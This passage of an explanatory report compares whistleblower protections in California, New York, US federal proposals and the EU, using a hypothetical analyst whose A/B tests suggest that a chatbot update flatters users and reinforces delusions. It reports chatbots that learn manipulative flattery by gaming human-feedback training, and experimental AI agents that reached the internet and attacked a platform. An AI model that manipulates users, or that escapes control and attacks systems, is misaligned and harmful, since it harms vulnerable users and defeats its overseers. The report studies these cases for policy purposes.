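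SB 53 makes such a case easier to prove. The employee must show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This division is sensible because the company holds most of the records of why it fired her. However, an objection to erotic chats is not a warning about a catastrophic risk, so the executive would need to have reported a suspected breach of the law. California's older rules place a similar burden on the employer in those cases.

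An employee can also ask a judge for a quick temporary order against retaliation. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in effect during an appeal. If the employee wins her case, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

Lawyers disagree about what compensation employees can claim. In its advice to employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects covered employees to be able to claim damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't specify damages or back pay, and that it permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. Greenberg Traurig is probably right about damages, because section 1107.1 adds its remedies to those in other state laws.

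The state can also fine a company for retaliating, but only up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in every 11 minutes or less. A lawsuit by the employee is a much greater deterrent.

### Section 1102.5 and suspected breaches of law

Section 1102.5 would suit the analyst better in several ways. It covers employees in any job and does not require a minimum number of deaths. She could report to a government or law enforcement agency, her manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, or testify to a public body holding an inquiry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the Attorney General must run a hotline for calls about possible violations of state or federal law and refer them to the appropriate authority.

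But section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors, and it doesn't protect reports of danger alone. The analyst would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken some law.

An employee could also report the company for breaking SB 53 itself, even if she is not a covered employee. According to LawAI, a large frontier developer breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risks or fails to follow its published safety framework. If that framework promised to check for manipulation, an employee might be able to report a release that skipped the check. OpenAI's employees might have had this option, but the company removed "mass manipulation" from its list of severe risks in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed.

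### Could manipulation break consumer law?

California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state used it in November 2026 to sue OpenAI over attacks by the company's experimental AI agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how securely it tested and monitored these models. The case shows that the state is willing to treat an AI company's safety claims as consumer deception, although the complaint is not about flattery.

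Other lawsuits concern manipulation more directly. The Florida Attorney General, suing under the state's deceptive trade practices law, alleges that minors have become addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion". MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes claims by families and users that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". These allegations don't prove that OpenAI broke the law, but an employee who reports similar conduct can cite them to show that her suspicion was reasonable.

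Under consumer law, the analyst's position would depend heavily on what her company had told the public. If it had said nothing about delusions, she could call the release careless but would struggle to call it deceptive. If it had announced that it tests every update and had found no sign of an increase in delusional conversations, her counts of 14 and 24 users would contradict the announcement, even though chance could explain the difference. She would have good grounds to report a suspected deception to the Attorney General. She could also argue that releasing the update without a larger test was "unfair", which does not require a false statement, but that term is vague, so it would be a risky basis for giving up her job.

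### The companion-chatbot law

California also regulates *companion chatbots*, which are designed for adaptive, human-like social interaction. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) sets out the main duties under SB 243, signed in October 2025. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and have protocols to prevent harmful content, for example about suicide or self-harm. They must also report to the state each year. The last requirements take effect by July 2027. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's summary in California Legislature records, operators must also remind minors to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them.

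In September 2026, Newsom signed more laws to protect children online. They include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Another children's safety bill, SB 1119, passed the Assembly on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). It would amend the main section of SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, so an employee who wants to rely on that law should check its latest text.

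SB 243 has no general rule against chatbots flattering adults or endorsing their delusions. If the analyst had found that the updated chatbot didn't follow the company's self-harm protocol, and the chatbot counted as a companion under the law, section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting a suspected violation. Evidence that it reinforced users' delusions would give her no such claim under SB 243, even if those users were in as much danger.

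Lawmakers have had trouble deciding how much to restrict chatbots. In 2025 Newsom objected to AB 1064, a stricter bill on minors' use of chatbots, because he thought it restricted conversational AI too broadly. A ban on "manipulative" replies to adults would raise the same difficulty, since a company would have to distinguish manipulation from comfort in millions of private conversations.

### Reporting to the SEC

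An employee who thinks her company has misled investors can report it to the SEC. The agency's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from hindering a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies, so whistleblowers could complain about OpenAI's contracts in 2024 even though the company had not gone public.

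Employees of an AI company would have more protection if the company were listed on a stock market. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), explains that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a public company's contractors and subcontractors, so the law might cover some annotators at outside vendors. Luskin adds that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to members of Congress and that its remedies include reinstatement and back pay with interest.

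Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Its employees will gain these rights once the company becomes subject to public-company reporting rules, and OpenAI's employees would gain them if OpenAI went public. Both companies would then have to describe their business and its risks to investors regularly, giving employees more public statements to compare with internal records.

The analyst still could not take every harm to the SEC. A company misleads investors if it misstates or leaves out something *material*, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. Ten more flagged users in one small test would hardly matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But suppose a year of tests showed that updates that brought users back more often also reinforced delusions, while the company credited its growth entirely to more useful answers. Investors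 might want to know that. Meta's settlement with the states shows that harm to users can cost a company a lot of money.

But investors care about such harm mainly because it might cost the company money. Manipulation would be hardest to present as a fraud on shareholders if it increased revenue and never led to a lawsuit.

### How people used SB 53 in its first year

The known complaints under SB 53 in 2026 came from outside the companies. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers a February accusation about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers a September complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including on loss of control.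 Outsiders can make this kind of complaint by comparing a company's promises with what it has published.

The biggest test of California's powers so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When the state sued in November, the front page of its complaint cited the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, even for an unsupervised cyberattack.

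The state might need help from insiders. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. An employee who had seen the full incident records could tell investigators which records to demand.

No retaliation lawsuit under section 1107.1 seems to have become public by early December 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB53* notes that covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, so employees may have made reports that the public hasn't seen. The Attorney General must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on whistleblowers' disclosures by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those annual reports could show whether anyone has used the law, but perhaps not whether it protected them.

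### The case for a narrow law

Lawmakers deliberately narrowed SB 53. An early version covered contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's backers dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, according to a later analysis by the committee (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that limited who qualified and weakened safeguards.

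Some of these limits have good reasons. LawAI accepts that employees who work on critical safety incidents are well placed to judge them, so the state should receive better-informed reports. A narrow law can also make companies' duties clearer. If SB 53 protected every complaint about harm to users, an employee who had argued unsuccessfully against giving the chatbot a friendlier tone might claim retaliation when the company later fired her for poor work, and judges would have to decide whether that tone was dangerous.

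SB 53 is less clear than this argument suggests. Employees cannot be sure who is covered, and few could estimate whether a new kind of accident would seriously injure 49 people or 51. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the state could make up for much of the law's weakness by interpreting it generously. That might help an employee whose job is hard to classify, but no reasonable interpretation would add flattery to the law's list of risks, which covers weapons, crimes and escapes from control.

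Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to limit who receives employees' reports than to limit what the reports can cover. SB 53 already sends reports to officials and managers, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* shows that the Attorney General must keep trade secrets out of the annual report. If an office can safely receive warnings about biological weapons, it can also safely receive warnings about users' delusions.

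A broader law faces a more practical objection. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. An official who received the analyst's results would need to understand A/B tests and classifier errors, and LawAI thinks the state still has to build that expertise. Many weak reports could also make the serious ones harder to find. But the state could ask for evidence of a serious danger to health without also requiring 50 casualties from a single incident.

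### A broader standard in New York and Congress

New York already has such a standard. Its general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can count as such a danger. An analyst in New York could argue that a chatbot that reinforces delusions endangers users' health. Her employer would probably reply that her result might be due to chance.

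New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and SB 53 as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's general whistleblower law is probably more useful than its frontier AI law to someone with evidence of manipulation.

No single federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in every industry. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report dangers from AI. It uses nearly the same standard as New York but would also protect reports of breaches of federal law. Gitau and colleagues list other strengths: employees could report to regulators or Congress, companies could not enforce an NDA against a protected report, and whistleblowers who suffered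 retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

The bill would not require a single incident, so the analyst would have a better chance than under SB 53. But she could still lose because, as Gitau and colleagues explain, she would have to report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just the danger itself. If her manager refused a larger test but agreed to check the results again in six months, the company could say that it had responded. They recommend deleting the phrase, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

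The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026 (PolicySoup, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has its own section against retaliation. Gitau and colleagues also want Grassley's bill to protect an employee who goes public after other channels have failed, or when a serious danger is imminent. Without that change, the bill would protect the analyst if she took her results to a senator but not if she gave them to a newspaper.

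## What European Union law protects

European Union law can protect an employee who takes evidence to a newspaper, and it bans some kinds of manipulative AI, which SB 53 does not. The protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, and the ban comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act.

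People who report breaches of the AI Act have had the Directive's protection since 2 August 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Before that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive, warned employees that they had no legal protection if they broke a confidentiality agreement to make such a report, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. In its commentary *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) argued that the Directive already applied, because it covers product safety laws and the AI Act is one.

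The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments signed in July 2026, did not delay the protection. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later and added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight important changes, none about whistleblowers. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no edits to Article 87 or to the ban on manipulation.

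### Who the Directive protects, and when

A directive sets out what each member state's law must achieve. If the analyst worked in Dublin, she would rely on the Irish law that carries out the Directive. Member states may give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

The Directive covers many more people than SB 53 and does not require them to have a risk-related job. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, trainees and anyone working under a company's contractors or suppliers, so it would include the annotators at outside vendors who rank a chatbot's replies. It also protects former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation over someone else's report.

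To qualify for protection, the analyst must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She may report a reasonable suspicion, including that someone is hiding a breach, and she remains protected if she is honestly mistaken. But a breach that has not happened yet must be "very likely to occur". This could be a problem if she reported before the update's release, because the rise in delusion-reinforcing chats in her test might be due to chance.

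An employee can report internally or go straight to a national authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. A national authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. An employee who reports to an EU body has the same protection.

### Going to a newspaper

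The Directive protects a person who makes information public in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation.

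If the analyst reports to an authority on 1 March and hears nothing, she could give her results to a newspaper from early June and keep her protection, or from early September if the authority can justify taking longer. The Directive is clearer than the right-to-warn letter, which set no such deadline, but it still leaves some room for argument. If the authority sent the company a list of questions in May, a court might consider that adequate even if the analyst did not.

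Publishing at once would be riskier. She could argue that the update was about to reach hundreds of millions of people and that some might never recover from a psychotic episode. Her employer would reply that a result with a *z* score of 1.6 does not show an imminent danger.

### Contracts, secrets and dismissal

A report that meets these conditions is protected even if the analyst signed a confidentiality agreement. If she reasonably believes that disclosing something is necessary to reveal a breach, she is not liable for breaking a contract, disclosing a trade secret, defaming the company or violating data protection rules. She could therefore give an authority the exact rise in the return rate, even if her company calls it a trade secret. But she would struggle to justify handing over private chats as necessary if her counts alone revealed the breach. The Directive also does not protect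 general criticism that reveals no breach, so a nondisparagement clause could still apply to that.

No contract can waive these rights, and the Directive specifically rules out waiving them through an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. Meta has used such an agreement to keep Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir. If she had been reporting a breach of EU law under the Directive's protection, she would have had a strong defense against Meta's claim.

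If the company fires the analyst, she need only prove that she made a report and lost her job. The court must then presume retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for firing her. California requires more proof from her, but it also requires "clear and convincing evidence" from the employer. The Directive does not specify how strong the employer's proof must be.

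The ban on retaliation also covers threats, bad references, blacklisting and financial loss, so it would probably stop a company from cancelling an employee's vested equity because she made a report. The Directive protects anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified, but the company could defend itself by showing that it did not know who had made the report when it fired her.

### What the ban on manipulation requires

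Employees have all this protection only if they have a breach to report. The most obvious one would be a breach of Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.4 billion.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions:

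1. A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

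A plausible causal chain must connect the technique, the decision and the harm. The guidelines advise reading the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. They are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

The first condition is easy to meet once a chatbot is available in Europe, wherever the company is based. An A/B test may also meet it, because the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, it is unclear whether the law would protect an employee who reports risks that arise only from use inside the company.

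### Can learned flattery count?

The Act's second condition is that manipulative techniques are used "purposefully". As the Commission reads it, this can cover a chatbot that learned to flatter by accident, although the word seems to exclude one. The Commission considers a technique purposeful if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to, and says the system itself can have such an aim even if nobody at the company does. Its guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues observed something very similar in their 2024 experiment with simulated users.

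Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. The Act's wording partly supports this, since the ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. But that phrase describes the result of the technique. A company could argue that the word "purposefully" must still have some meaning, and that it excludes a chatbot's habit that nobody planned or wanted. A court that read the ban narrowly might agree.

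The Commission does not count a system as purposefully manipulative if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely significant harm. This partial defence would depend largely on what staff knew and did. A company could use it if it had tested for sycophancy and corrected what it found, but would find that harder if it had ignored its own testers.

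The analyst might do better to call the chatbot deceptive, because the guidelines treat deceptive techniques as a separate category to which the word "purposefully" does not apply. They define these techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. A chatbot that agrees that strangers are sending the user coded messages is presenting false information. The company would probably call this an ordinary error, because the guidelines generally excuse a system that "incidentally" states falsehoods if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But an error looks less incidental if it becomes more common when training rewards agreement. Training records like those at Meta could help show that this happened.

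### Distorted decisions and significant harm

The analyst's evidence is weakest on the third condition. Her classifier counted chats in which the chatbot reinforced a delusion, but nobody recorded what the users did next. Under the guidelines, impaired decision-making can involve the formation of beliefs, and a likely effect is enough. She would still need some reason to think that users would act on what they read. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such actions in conversations with Claude, such as users having confronted supposed conspirators. If the analyst's company had run a similar check on both halves of its A/B test, she could report the missing evidence.

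Authorities will usually ask how an average member of the affected group would respond. This test could defeat a case about delusions, because a reasonably well-informed person does not believe in coded messages, whatever a chatbot says. But the Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised or affects vulnerable people.

The ban in Article 5(1)(b) might fit some users' cases better. It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it does not require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban could protect a user with a chronic psychotic illness. Loneliness is not on the list, although the guidelines say that exploiting it may break Article 5(1)(a).

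Persuasion remains legal, and the Commission's test is roughly whether the system is open about what it is doing, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Dana's chatbot openly praised her plan for a second bakery but didn't mention the closed cafés, which she needed to know about to weigh the plan. She would also have to show that a franker answer would have changed her mind.

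EU law is much more favourable to the analyst than SB 53 on the last condition, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and they can take into account psychological harm that builds up slowly. EU law does not require fifty people to suffer in a single incident. Dana's loss of her savings might well count as significant harm.

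The Commission's examples of the psychological harm that the ban addresses include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission considers a companion that is merely designed to seem human and keeps users more engaged to be outside the ban, provided that it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Either app could have a higher return rate, so the analyst would also need evidence of harm.

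Companies are not responsible for harm from outside causes that they could not reasonably foresee, such as a user's bereavement. An authority would therefore want to know what the company could have foreseen and whether it tried to reduce the risk, which is where an insider can contribute most. If the analyst proposed a larger test and a manager refused, the dated messages would show that someone at the company had considered the danger. Article 5(1)(a) does not require her to prove that the manager wanted anyone to be harmed.

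### Duties on the largest models

The AI Act also places duties on companies that provide *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among these risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these providers must also evaluate their models, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

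These duties could give the analyst an easier breach to report. If her company had never assessed whether its model manipulated people, she could report that omission without proving that any user made a bad decision. The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes indirectly, so if the company had hidden such a case, she might be able to report that too.

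A company could reasonably argue that flattery is not a systemic risk, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and other models flatter users too. Williams and colleagues produced targeted manipulation with a model that was small even in 2024. The best answer is that systemic risk also depends on a model's reach, and a small model in a laboratory cannot affect people on the scale that ChatGPT can.

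Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with these duties, according to Wilson Sonsini. GPT-4o is one such model, and HH, the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew, was a version of it. The AI Act's ban on manipulation was already in force when OpenAI released HH in April 2025, but an employee in Europe who reported HH under the Act would not yet have had a clear right to the Directive's protection.

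### Consumer law

Even then, an employee in Europe could instead report a breach of consumer protection law, which the Directive has always covered. Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's view that some AI-related activities may fall within the Directive's scope for this reason.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading or aggressive business practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Nobody has to prove that a consumer actually took such a decision, and the European Commission notes that there is no threshold of significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. This law would be relevant to an employee with evidence that a companion chatbot made users feel guilty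 when they tried to cancel a subscription.

It would fit Dana's case less well because she rented the shop as a business owner, whereas the AI Act protects people in any role. She also wasn't buying anything from the chatbot's provider when she rented it. For the delusional users, an authority would have to decide whether the chatbot's replies had affected a purchase, such as renewing a paid plan.

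### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened an online channel for insiders. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to people with a professional connection to a provider that the Office supervises, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Insiders can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the Office ask them follow-up questions without learning their identity.

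According to Pingen, the Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI, which gave the Office limited advice on drafting the channel's policies, says that three designated staff receive all reports and need a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it cannot verify these protections in practice.

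Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has sole responsibility for systems that run on the same company's own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority would normally handle a companion app that uses another company's model, as Replika once used OpenAI's. The AI Office would still supervise the provider of the underlying model, so someone reporting a flattering app might have to report to both.

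The tool covers enough subjects for the analyst to use it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says that it accepts reports about prohibited practices and about the rules for general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool that anyone can use. Dana could complain there, though not anonymously, but she would first have to suspect that the chatbot had misled her.

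An analyst's report could be useful even if she sent no confidential documents. The AI Office can demand records from the provider of a general-purpose model and fine it for supplying misleading ones. If she told the Office the date of the A/B test and the name of the classifier, the Office could request the results from the company. But if she worked in a small team, a precise request might still allow the company to identify her.

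### Staff in California

An employee in San Francisco can use the tool, but AIWI says that the Directive protects people from retaliation only if their contracts are under EU law. Her employer must follow the AI Act when it offers a chatbot in Europe, yet it might be able to fire her for reporting a breach of the Act to the AI Office. California's section 1102.5 would probably not help, because it covers reports of breaches of American law. She would have to rely on anonymity, and if the company identified her, an American court might still enforce her confidentiality agreement.

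AIWI suggests that she might gain some protection by also reporting to the SEC if her evidence showed that the company had misled shareholders. The size of the EU's fines could help her, since investors might well care that a company had concealed a breach that could cost it 7 percent of its turnover. The SEC has a separate procedure, and a report to the AI Office alone would not count as a report to the SEC, so she would need a lawyer before contacting either agency.

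This table compares her position with that of the analyst in Dublin:

| Question | Dublin, under EU law | San Francisco, under California law |
|---|---|---|
| Would a contractor have protection? | Yes | No |
| Could she report reinforced delusions? | Possibly, as prohibited manipulation, an unmanaged systemic risk or an unfair commercial practice | Not as a catastrophic risk, but possibly as consumer deception |
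| Which outside authority could she tell? | A national authority or the AI Office | The Attorney General or another suitable US agency |
| Could she go to a newspaper? | Yes, under certain conditions | Without explicit protection |
| What must she prove if the company fires her? | That she reported and lost her job | That her report probably contributed to the dismissal |
| Could her contract force her into arbitration? | Not if that limited her rights under the Directive | Possibly |

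### Enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained its full enforcement powers and whistleblowers gained their protection. The Office can inspect models, require changes and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model. Neither the Commission's announcement that month nor Wilson Sonsini's account of the new powers mentions a case that began with an insider's report, or a fine for manipulation. The Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions in which it asks a company how it is meeting its duties. An insider's report could change what the Office asks there without the public hearing of it.

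Some figures may eventually appear, because member states that collect statistics centrally must send the Commission annual data on the reports their national authorities receive and the investigations that follow. This requirement does not cover reports made directly to the AI Office, where an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic would most likely send one.

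## How an insider's account can be checked and how courts obtain the same records

An official in Brussels or California who receives the analyst's report has to decide whether to believe it. The analyst may be honest but mistaken, and her company will probably offer an innocent explanation. But her account concerns stored numbers and messages, so an investigator can check much of it if the analyst describes those records precisely. Some investigators can also force the company to hand over the records.

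### What makes a claim convincing

Suppose the analyst writes that her company knew an update was manipulating people and released it because users came back more often. Her figures mean little without the company's written definitions. The return rate in her test rose from 60.0 to 61.2 percent, but if the company counts anyone who opens the app, a new notification could have caused the rise without any change in the chatbot's replies. Her classifier needs even more explanation, because it looks for chats in which the chatbot agrees with a delusion and could wrongly flag those of someone writing a spy novel about coded messages. She should therefore supply the classifier's instructions and the results of any human review of a sample of the flagged chats.

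The investigator also needs the results of the company's other tests. The classifier flagged 14 users in the control group and 24 in the group with the update. An update with no effect would produce a rise at least that large about 5 percent of the time. If the company tested 12 updates that had no effect in a year, the chance that at least one of them looked this bad would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. An insider who brought only the year's worst result might therefore be reporting a difference due to chance.

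The complete set could also strengthen her case. If 10 of the 12 updates had raised the number of flagged users, chance would be a poor explanation, because 12 tosses of a fair coin give 10 or more heads only about 2 percent of the time.

To show that the company "knew", the insider needs names and dates. If she sent the counts to the launch manager on 4 March and the company released the update on 10 March, the manager had them six days before the release. A reply from him would show that he had read them.

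It is harder to rule out that people came back because the chatbot had become more useful. The best evidence would be a test of a third version, with every change in the update except the one suspected of causing flattery. Some companies may already have such versions, since OpenAI combined its planned changes in many slightly different candidates before it chose HH, the flattering update of April 2025. Imagine that the analyst's company had tested a version without the reward signal for users' approval:

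| Version | Users who came back within a week | Users who finished their task | Test replies that endorsed a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60.0% | 70% | 12% |
| Full update | 61.2% | 70% | 21% |
| Update without the approval signal | 60.1% | 70% | 12% |

In these invented results, the approval signal accounts for nearly all of the rise in returns and all of the extra false agreement, and users got no more done. The company could still answer that people returned because they enjoyed a friendlier tone, which is a legitimate reason. A fourth version that is equally warm but corrects false beliefs would test that answer. If as many people returned to it, the company could have had its friendlier chatbot without the false agreement. If fewer did, the agreement itself was probably bringing people back.

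### How honest insiders go wrong

Most employees see only part of a company's work. Another team may have repeated the analyst's test with 200,000 users per group and found no rise in flagged chats, then stored the result in a folder she couldn't open. An investigator should ask her which other teams might have relevant results.

An insider can also mistake one small study for what the whole company knew. An intern's slide about 40 users may carry the same logo as a study of 40,000, and Facebook's slide about teenage girls and body image was based on answers from fewer than 150 girls. To show that the company's leaders knew of a finding, the insider has to trace it from the person who commissioned the study to the managers who received it and the decision in which they used or ignored it. A weak study that only one team saw may still show that the company had a reason to look further.

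An insider's memory can also be wrong, especially once the outcome is known. A tester who found HH a little gushing in April 2025 might sincerely remember, a year later, having warned of a disaster. Notes written before the release protect against this, particularly if they contain a prediction. A message predicting that users would complain within a week is better evidence of foresight than one expressing doubt about the tone.

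Companies often question an insider's motives, sometimes with good reason. Someone who lost a promotion may pick the most damaging documents, and someone hoping for a reward may exaggerate. Such motives don't change the contents of a dated file, and they matter most where the investigator relies on the insider's judgment, such as her impression that managers didn't care or her choice of which files to copy. The investigator can correct for a biased selection by getting the rest of the files.

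### What 30 earlier whistleblowers had in common

Whistleblowers often have both grudges and good intentions. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at people who exposed wrongdoing between 1978 and 2020 in 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They drew the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. They used interviews, news reports and academic articles to answer 58 questions about each case, which usually took between 90 minutes and three hours. They left answers open where the evidence was unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

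At least 26 of the 30 seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least 10 also had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Because people tend to describe themselves kindly, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered colleagues who had known and kept quiet. Motives are still hard to judge from press interviews, and reporters may prefer to write about sympathetic people. But an investigator who dismissed everyone with a grudge would have turned away at least a third of this group.

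Only four of them used a legal process that could have paid them, so the small role of money doesn't show that rewards fail. Beri and Baker favour rewards and point to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. On a penalty of $20 million, the analyst would get between $2 million and $6 million, far more than the $900,000 in vested equity she might lose by speaking out. But she would be unwise to count on a reward, because in the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. A reward would also make it easy for her company's lawyers to ask her in court whether she spoke out for the money.

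Four of the 30 whistleblowers tried to stay anonymous. All four succeeded at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment or dismissal, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually told someone outside it.

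At least 90 percent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Such understanding may be rarer at an AI company, where one person knows how users behaved and another knows what the reward signals were.

The lists cover well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so they leave out people who reported a problem and got nowhere, and people who said nothing. They probably also miss many anonymous whistleblowers, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, since a named person makes a better news story. The retaliation figure could be too high, because cruel treatment makes a case famous, or too low, because a company that frightens someone early may keep the case from becoming known. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37 to 75 percent.

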